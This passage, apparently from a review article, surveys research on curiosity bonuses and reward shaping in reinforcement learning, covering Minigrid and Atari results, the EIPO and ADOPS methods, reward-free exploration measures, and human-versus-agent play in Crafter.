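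| Bonus | Route, weak bonus | Training, weak bonus | Route, strong bonus | Training, strong bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.9 | 2.95 million | 634.8 | never learned |
| Plain count | 37.3 | 1.46 million | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 1.67 million | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 1.85 million | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 0.87 million | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

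The weak bonus halved the training time and added just over one step to the route, which many designers would consider a good trade-off. In the other setting, the agent without a bonus never learned the task. This failure must come from the higher discount factor, since α does not affect an agent without a bonus. With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal but took 62 steps when 38 were enough. With GRM, it still reached the goal and avoided most of the extra steps.

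Forbes and colleagues measured the spread across 16 parallel copies of the game, not across separate training runs, so small differences in the table may not be reliable. Without normalisation, PBIM never learned the task in the second setting.

The other test of PBIM was a classic exercise in which the agent walks along a cliff to a goal. Agents with an RND bonus kept exploring and failed to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM scored as well as agents with no bonus. On a map 50 squares long, agents with PBIM scored significantly better than those with no bonus, although none of the agents learned to finish reliably.

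### Where the bonus changes the route

Scores alone do not show how a bonus changes an agent's behaviour, so Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, recorded where trained agents spent their time. They chose five Minigrid maps, most of which an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare behaviour with and without one. Agents received extrinsic reward only for reaching the goal, and received more for reaching it faster.

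The researchers tested a visit count, ICM and Max Entropy as bonuses, each with and without GRM. Max Entropy rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action uncertain, so it encourages variety without measuring novelty. For every combination of map and method, they chose β by hand and trained ten agents.

To compare two agents, they ran each for 5,000 steps on the same map and counted the steps spent on each square. The policy divergence is

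$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left|S_{(i,j)} - S'_{(i,j)}\right|,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the two agents' counts for a square and $N$ is 5,000. It is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never use the same square. For example, if one agent spends 60% of its steps in the left corridor and 40% in the right, and another does the reverse, the divergence is 0.4, provided they spread their time within each corridor in the same way. The table gives averages over ten versions of each map, always compared with agents trained without a bonus.

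| Bonus | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Max Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agents without a bonus in only five of the twelve comparisons, even though it leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The results don't include how far two agents trained without a bonus diverge from each other. If chance alone often produces a divergence of 0.3, some of the numbers in the table are weak evidence of the bonus's effect.

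Bonuses helped where the reward was hard to find. On the small DoorKey map, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, while all the agents with the count bonus or ICM learned it, and did so sooner. On a 16 by 16 version, only count bonuses worked, succeeding in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

In the four-room map, where the start and the goal move from game to game, almost every agent with a bonus earned less than the agents without one. Agents trained with ICM or Max Entropy spent too long searching the rooms near the start and seldom reached the room with the goal. GRM helped both of them but hurt the agent with the count bonus, which explored the other three rooms and hardly went near the goal.

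The bonus sometimes changed behaviour for the better. The quickest way across the empty room is along the top wall and then down the right-hand side, because each additional turn takes an extra step. Agents without a bonus sometimes took other routes, while Max Entropy agents, whose divergence was 0.77, almost always took the quickest one. On the map where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, ICM produced the most direct path, again with a divergence of 0.77. A high divergence can therefore mean either that the bonus made the agent's play worse or that it helped the agent improve on a mediocre policy.

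All these agents were still learning when training stopped. The settings in the paper imply about 2 million steps per run (1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 copies of the game), but other parts of the paper give 10 million and 20 million. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect that with longer training, agents without a bonus would reach the best route, as would agents with a fading bonus such as the count.

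### Do the gains carry over to other Atari games?

Much of the evidence for adding curiosity to the score comes from Montezuma's Revenge. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether the gains extend to other games. They kept the learning algorithm fixed, using a successor to DQN called Rainbow, and changed only the bonus. Earlier comparisons had often changed both, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the improvement.

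"Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment" tested exploration bonuses with the Rainbow learning algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge, the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had identified as hard to explore, and some easier games. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve scores in Montezuma's Revenge or in the hard games as a group. In the easier games, a bonus could lower the score, sometimes below that of ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action a small fraction of the time.

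This is consistent with Burda and colleagues' success with RND and PPO in Montezuma's Revenge, but it suggests that the bonus needs the right learning algorithm or a great deal of play, and that success in one famous game is a poor guide to performance in others. The later conference paper, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), also warns that good results in a single domain have obscured how these methods perform more broadly.

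Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with PPO on 61 Atari games. They estimated that PPO with an RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of improvement over PPO trained on the score alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. This is roughly the chance that a run with the bonus beats a run without it on a randomly chosen game, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help.

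That average doesn't show how much the results varied between games. Agents with the bonus did much better in Montezuma's Revenge and much worse in James Bond, an action game that researchers usually class as easy to explore.

### Letting the algorithm set the weight

Chen and colleagues tuned β separately for each game so that the weighted bonus was about as large as the score reward. With this tuning, RND improved substantially in James Bond but got worse in Yars' Revenge, a shooting game. James Bond counts as easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the score reward worked better there than a small one.

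Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) adjusts the balance between the game score and the curiosity bonus while the agent trains. It aims to maximise the two combined, on condition that the agent scores as high as the best score-only policy would. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it as a stand-in.

The main policy then receives

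$$(1+\alpha)\,r^e + r^i,$$

where $r^i$ already includes its starting weight and α is a number that EIPO learns (it has nothing to do with the α in the DoorKey bonus). If the main policy scores less than the score-only policy, α rises and the score counts for more. If it scores more, curiosity seems to be helping and α falls. At α = 0 the two rewards have their starting weights, and at α = 3 the score counts four times as much.

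Training two policies separately would require twice as much play. EIPO avoids this by keeping them similar and alternating between them, so that each can learn from games the other has played. It switches when the current stage stops making progress.

In the game with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, while the agent explored. α levelled off once the agent found the goal, then rose after about a million steps, as the agent turned to collecting the reward. EIPO scored higher than either RND or score-only training.

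On the 61 Atari games, EIPO's probability of improvement over score-only training was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67. It matched the better of the other two methods in Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond. In most games α rose during training, so the agents explored early and concentrated on points later. In Carnival, a shooting gallery, α instead fell near the end of training, and the score jumped.

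Chen and colleagues also tested a bonus that shrinks steadily in every game. It beat ordinary RND overall, but EIPO's probability of improvement over it was 0.59. Carnival helps explain why a fixed schedule is not enough, because a steadily shrinking bonus would have reduced curiosity there just when the agent needed more of it.

EIPO's advantage over RND is less clear in games where curiosity matters most. In the games where RND beat score-only training, EIPO's average score relative to PPO was 436 and RND's was 385, but the confidence intervals were wide, at 109 to 875 for EIPO and 86 to 757 for RND. EIPO's gains in easy games did not come with worse results in these harder games, but there is little evidence that it improved on RND here. Its gains were also less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with ICM.

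EIPO does not guarantee that the agent will learn a policy that maximizes the score. It compares the main policy with what the score-only policy has learned so far, and both may be missing the same rewards.

### Guarantees in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the methods that do carry a guarantee on Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus. With PBIM, the agent never scored a point and soon learned to stand completely still. Games can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus, the amount PBIM subtracts on the last step for a bonus earned on the first is more than 10¹⁹ times the original bonus. On the small DoorKey map, where games last at most 640 steps, the same discount factor gives a multiplier of at most about 620.

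GRM avoids the explosion if the delay is short, and a delay of one step worked best. With that delay, however, the agent gets a bonus for entering a new place and a penalty for it on the next step, so it can quickly learn that seeking novelty brings no net reward. Both the normalised and ordinary versions of GRM scored significantly lower than plain RND, based on ten runs of each version and twenty of RND.

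The researchers also adapted a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES). They steadily reduced the bonus's weight to zero over the first half of training, leaving the second half for the agent to settle on the best policy for the score. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The final difference from RND was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

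These failures do not contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that the shaped reward and the score have the same best policies, not that training will find one. An agent with no bonus also satisfies this guarantee, but in the main RND experiment it scored less than a third as much as the agent with the unprotected bonus, because it had no practical way of learning the best policy.

The right potential can help an agent learn, but the theorem doesn't specify which one to use. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy, which sped up learning in a small grid world. Knowing those values for Montezuma's Revenge would require having already solved the game.

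Forbes and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker restriction on the bonus. Potential-based methods make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does next, so in the long run it cannot favour one action over another. The guarantee requires only that the bonus never make an action that is worse for the score look better than the best one. A bonus that meets this condition can still favour some actions indefinitely.

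Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), checks for this at every step. The agent keeps separate estimates of future score and future bonuses. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the score and the bonuses it expects under its current policy, and let $Q_E$ and $Q_I$ be what it expects if it takes a particular action first. ADOPS adds this correction to the bonus:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min\big(0,\; V_E + V_I - Q_E - Q_I - \epsilon\big) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E,\\ \max\big(0,\; V_E + V_I - Q_E - Q_I\big) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E, \end{cases}$$

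where ε is a tiny positive number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 1.0 from the score and 0.5 from bonuses, for a total of 1.5. A detour past something unfamiliar would lower the expected score to 0.8 but raise the bonuses to 0.9. The agent would prefer the detour because its total is 1.7, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by just over 0.2, which makes the detour slightly worse than continuing. If the detour offered only 0.6 in bonuses, its total would be 1.4, and ADOPS would not change the bonus. If an action raises the expected score to 1.2 but offers only 0.1 in bonuses, ADOPS adds 0.2 to bring the total up to 1.5.

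The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that a single changed action would improve. The estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues tested a variant, ADOPES, in which the correction starts at zero and grows to full strength. The agent begins with an ordinary RND bonus, as it does under PIES, but unlike under PIES, it still has a bonus at the end of training.

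All the versions of ADOPS finished with higher average scores than RND and significantly higher scores than PIES. ADOPES did best and was the only version to beat RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, over 20 runs each). A version that started with half the usual bonus learned fastest, which suggests that PIES had done well early on because it lowered a standard weight that was too high.

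The evidence that ADOPS outperforms RND is modest. The researchers compared three versions of ADOPS with RND, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.11. They also tested only one game, a practice that Taïga and colleagues had criticised.

ADOPS's dependence on estimates could matter most where the agent needs curiosity. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has never reached the final room estimates that using a key will earn more points than saving it. ADOPS would then treat saving the key as the worse action and limit any bonus for it.

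## How often curiosity and score agree across many games

Researchers reported on most of the games described so far because an agent did something notable in them, so these games are a poor guide to how often curiosity raises a score. The broadest count comes from the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, who trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games and compared their scores with those of an agent that presses buttons at random. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored the random agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%.

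An appendix to the study gives about 71% and 67% for most of training. With 48 games, that is a difference of about two games for each kind of agent. Compared directly, the two kinds did about equally well, with inverse-dynamics features ahead in 55% of games.

### Random play is a low bar

An agent can beat random play and still play very badly. Researchers often use a scale on which random play scores 0% and the average human scores 100%:

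$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

If random play scores 100 in a game and people score 1,100, an agent that scores 110 beats random play but has a normalised score of only 1%.

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) reports the curious agents' results on this scale for 47 games. It compares them with DQN trained briefly on the score, and with an agent that received a small constant reward for every step it survived.

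| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above random | Games at human level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Curiosity, inverse-dynamics features | 8.5% | 24.5% | 34 | 5 |
| Curiosity, random features | 7.3% | 29.0% | 36 | 6 |
| Reward for staying alive | 0.7% | 57.7% | 26 | 8 |
| DQN, 10 million steps on the score | 9.9% | 28.1% | 41 | 7 |

In a typical game, the curious agents got less than a tenth of the way from random play to human play. DQN's results were close to this, even though it learned from the score. The means are much higher than the medians because of a few games with very high scores.

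In this count, random features beat random play in more games than inverse-dynamics features did, the reverse of the original result. The difference is too small to rank the two.

Even if curiosity had nothing to do with the score, we should expect a curious agent to beat a random one more than half the time in games where random play scores almost nothing, because an agent can hardly do worse there. The 36 wins in 48 games are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the expected share were half, in which case that many wins would be very unlikely by chance.

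### Atlantis and Ice Hockey

In some games the curious agents scored about the same as random play, and in others they seemed to minimise the score. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of poor results. In Atlantis, the player fires from fixed gun posts at ships passing over a city. In Ice Hockey, two small teams try to hit a puck into each other's goal.

They offer two explanations without saying which applies to which game. The score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or the agent may fail to explore efficiently.

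The first explanation could fit Ice Hockey if conceding a goal looks as novel as scoring one. An agent could then see varied play and still lose heavily. Under the second explanation, the agent would repeat a narrow routine and see little of the game, so we couldn't infer from its low score whether novelty and points go together.

These explanations call for different remedies, because a better learning algorithm might fix a failure to explore but could make an agent with an unhelpful reward score perform even worse. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to measure how much an agent explored without using the score.

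### Measuring exploration without the score

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated measures of this kind from recordings of previously trained agents. The recordings came from Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task in which the player chops down trees for wood.

The researchers recorded seven agents in each Atari game, for 100 million frames each. One did nothing, one acted at random and one was PPO trained on the score. The other four used RND or ICM, with each method trained once on curiosity alone and once on curiosity plus the score. In Minecraft, the researchers left out the two ICM agents and recorded 12 million frames for each of the others. In total, there were 26 combinations of agent and game.

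To make the calculations manageable, they shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then counted how often each action led from one of these small images to another, and computed three measures for each agent.

**Input entropy** is high when an agent sees many different images and spreads its time evenly among them. If $p_i$ is the share of its time that the agent spends on image $i$, then

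$$C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

**Information gain** measures how much the agent could learn about the game from its experience. For each image and action, the calculation starts with the belief that all possible next images are equally likely, and updates it when the data contain a new outcome. Information gain is the total drop in uncertainty across these beliefs, and seeing the same outcome again adds nothing to it.

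**Empowerment** measures the agent's influence over what it sees. For a current image $x$, an action $a$ and the next image $x'$,

$$E = H[a \mid x] - H[a \mid x, x'],$$

where $H$ stands for entropy. This is how much the next image reveals about the action the agent took. If an agent chooses evenly among four actions and each leads to a different image, empowerment is ln 4, or about 1.39. If all four lead to the same image, it is 0.

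Matusch and colleagues also measured each agent's similarity to human players as the number of images both had seen divided by the number either had seen. The overlap was small in every game. The most human-like agents reached 3.5% in Breakout and 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Seaquest, the RND agent trained on curiosity alone had an input entropy of 17.0, compared with 12.4 for the random agent. This is equivalent to spending equal time on about 24 million images rather than about 250,000. Yet the RND agent earned slightly less reward per step, 0.142 against 0.155. PPO earned 0.764 while seeing little more variety than the random agent. Burda and colleagues' first explanation fits this case, because the RND agent found plenty of novelty but few points came with it.

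In Breakout, by contrast, both purely curious agents had high entropy and earned more reward per step than PPO, which trained on the score.

### How closely the measures follow the score

Matusch and colleagues then correlated each measure with the game's reward and with similarity to human play. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

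| Game | Reward: entropy | Reward: information gain | Reward: empowerment | Human similarity: entropy | Human similarity: information gain | Human similarity: empowerment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
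| All four | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Across all four games combined, every measure correlates more strongly with human play than with the score. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better than task rewards for building agents that behave like people. The pooled correlations are statistically significant, but those for single games are not, because each is based on only five or seven agents.

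The agent that does nothing has a large effect on these numbers. It earns no reward and sees little variety, so including it produces a positive correlation even if the other agents show none. If we recalculate the correlation between entropy and reward from the published values without that agent, it stays at 0.85 in Breakout but falls to about −0.1 in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge and about −0.2 in Minecraft. The Minecraft figure is especially unreliable because the other four agents' rewards ranged only from 0.0011 to 0.0013. Among the agents that act, more variety clearly went with more reward in only one of the four games, Breakout.

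Entropy's correlation with human play holds up somewhat better. Without the inactive agent, it is about 0.8 in Breakout and 0.6 in Seaquest, but close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

Some results also depend on how the researchers defined their measures. Information gain's pooled correlation with reward changed from 0.49 to −0.44 when they counted repeated outcomes. They counted each outcome only once because the games are close to deterministic, so seeing an outcome again should teach the agent little. They acknowledge that the set of human recordings was small and that they don't know what instructions the players received.

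### Correlation and optimisation

Even a reliable correlation would not let a designer predict what happens when an agent is trained to maximise the measure. The correlation comes from recordings of agents that were mostly pursuing something else. Training favours whatever behaviour gives the highest value, which may be unlike anything in those recordings.

In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy of the five agents because moving the camera produces many different images. Entropy and reward had a correlation of 0.98 in this game, but an agent trained to maximize entropy might learn to swing the camera around and never chop down a tree.

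Viteri and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the policies that maximise each intrinsic reward, as they do with their alarm machine and its random display. This method shows what a perfect learner would do, while correlations describe imperfect learners. Neither shows what a particular algorithm will have learned by the end of training.

### Do designers make curiosity pay?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises the score because of how people design games. They compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who are good at guiding people through a place. A designer who wants players to keep going can put new scenery, enemies or abilities just beyond each challenge. This gives a novelty-seeking agent a reason to overcome the challenge, as in Mario's levels.

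In support, they cite four works on game design: Costikyan's book *Uncertainty in Games*, a paper by Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek on a formal approach to design, Lazzaro's work on emotion in play, and a study by Wouters and colleagues of curiosity, back story and foreshadowing. These works are about human players, and they make it plausible that designers use curiosity to lead people forward. But a neural network's prediction error isn't necessarily highest where a person would be most curious.

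Results from Guo and colleagues give a rough idea of how often curiosity and score agree. They trained BYOL-Explore, RND and ICM on curiosity alone in ten Atari games that are hard to explore. The table compares their best average scores during training in five of those games with those of an agent trained only on the score.

| Game | Average human | BYOL-Explore, curiosity only | RND, curiosity only | ICM, curiosity only | Score only |
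|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 | 91,921 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 | 18,253 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 34.0 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 | 13,541 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 | 671 |

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and each hop can change a cube's colour. Playing well therefore keeps producing new patterns, much as it does in Breakout. BYOL-Explore, trained without the score, earned more than twice as many points as the other agent, which was trained with it.

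In Freeway, the player scores a point by guiding a chicken across a busy road, then starts again from the same familiar position at the bottom. All three curious agents scored about half the human average or less. This contrast fits the idea that curiosity helps when progress reveals something new. But RND and ICM did much worse than BYOL-Explore in Q*bert, so the score also depends on how well the agent explores.

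### Survival and easy games

A rival explanation is that curious agents tend to avoid dying, and in many games players score more points the longer they survive. The score could then rise even if the designer had not deliberately placed novelty along the player's route.

The agent rewarded for staying alive reached human level in eight games, more than either curious agent. But it beat random play in only 26 of the 47 games, and its median normalised score was 0.7%. Survival therefore does not seem to explain the curious agents' smaller gains across a wider range of games.

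The comparison is uneven because this agent used a different learning algorithm and, unlike the curious agents, received the end-of-episode signal. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* included this agent to test how much an agent could achieve with an explicit instruction not to die.

The games may also be easy. If an agent can stumble on points by trying a few unfamiliar things, almost any method that makes it act more purposefully than random play will raise its score. Results on harder Atari games give this some support. With agents trained on curiosity alone, neither RND nor ICM reached the human average in any of Guo and colleagues' ten games, while BYOL-Explore reached it in three, including Montezuma's Revenge.

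Guo and colleagues also tried curiosity alone on eight three-dimensional tasks designed to be hard to explore. To earn any reward, the agent had to complete a sequence of precise interactions with objects. BYOL-Explore made some progress on two tasks but did poorly on most. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the much sparser reward. The result fits the view that Atari is easy, but it also fits the design explanation, because these tasks were built to test learning algorithms rather than to keep a player interested.

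### Games where surprise and the task separate

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built two simple games in which the same intrinsic reward has opposite effects. In Maze, the agent has to find a goal, and nothing else moves. In Butterflies, it has to catch butterflies that move at random.

One agent's reward was its surprise at each state, −log p, where p was the state's probability under a simple model fitted to what the agent had already seen in that episode. Another agent's reward was log p, so it got more reward by avoiding surprise.

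The agent that sought surprise learned to reach the goal in Maze, because it could see something different only by moving. In Butterflies, it avoided catching the butterflies, because those left flying kept the scene varied. The agent that avoided surprise caught the butterflies, which made the scene more predictable, but stood still in Maze.

Hugessen and colleagues then let a third agent choose between the two rewards at the start of each episode. It favoured whichever reward moved the entropy of its experience further from a random agent's, in either direction:

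$$f = \frac{|H - H_{\text{random}}|}{H_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If seeking surprise raises it to 15 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 9, the changes are 50% and 10%, so the agent learns to seek surprise. Of the agents trained on an intrinsic reward, only this adaptive agent and the one that always sought surprise consistently found the goal in Maze.

The rule is limited because a larger change in entropy does not necessarily bring the agent closer to completing the task. On a small Butterflies map, avoiding the butterflies was as hard as catching them, so the two rewards changed entropy by about the same amount. The size of the change therefore gave the agent little help in choosing between them.

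Maze and Butterflies show that surprise can work against a task, but they differ in many ways. A more controlled test of the design explanation would change only what progress reveals in a single game. For instance, researchers could train curious agents on a version of Breakout in which bricks give points but never disappear. If curious agents play Breakout well because the wall changes, they should score lower on this version.

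### People and agents in Crafter

If designers arrange games for human curiosity, it helps to know how people explore without a set goal. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people with agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight enemies in a world that changes with each new game.

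The researchers analysed play by 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older. Participants watched a short video about the controls and could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers counted achievements, such as making a tool, and measured how much of the map each player visited.

Two kinds of agent learned from intrinsic rewards. NovelD uses RND to reward an agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and APT rewards it for reaching a wide variety of states. A third kind learned from an extrinsic reward, given mainly for achievements. Each kind had 13 training runs of a million steps each.

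Adults did better on average than the intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration. The agents trained on extrinsic reward also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, and matched adults on the average share of achievements reached in each game. They did well partly because most of the measures count the achievements they were trained to reach.

APT appears to have failed to explore. It was rewarded for variety, but the researchers calculated that it ended with lower entropy than the other two trained agents. The reward may still have worked as designed to some extent, because APT measured variety in a different representation of the game from the one the researchers used.

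People who saw a wider variety of states (entropy) and had more influence over them (empowerment) also tended to reach more achievements. Information gain showed no such relationship. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions that have no effect. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so they propose rewarding variety early in exploration and control later.

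People had one advantage in this comparison. More than half the adults and about three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft, so they could guess that trees provide wood and that wood is useful for making tools. The agents had to discover this themselves and needed over 100 times as many interactions to reach a similar level.

People may also explore by setting themselves goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as "I need to mine some stuff", reached more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Children who already understood the game may have had more goals to talk about, so the correlation doesn't show that stating goals helped.
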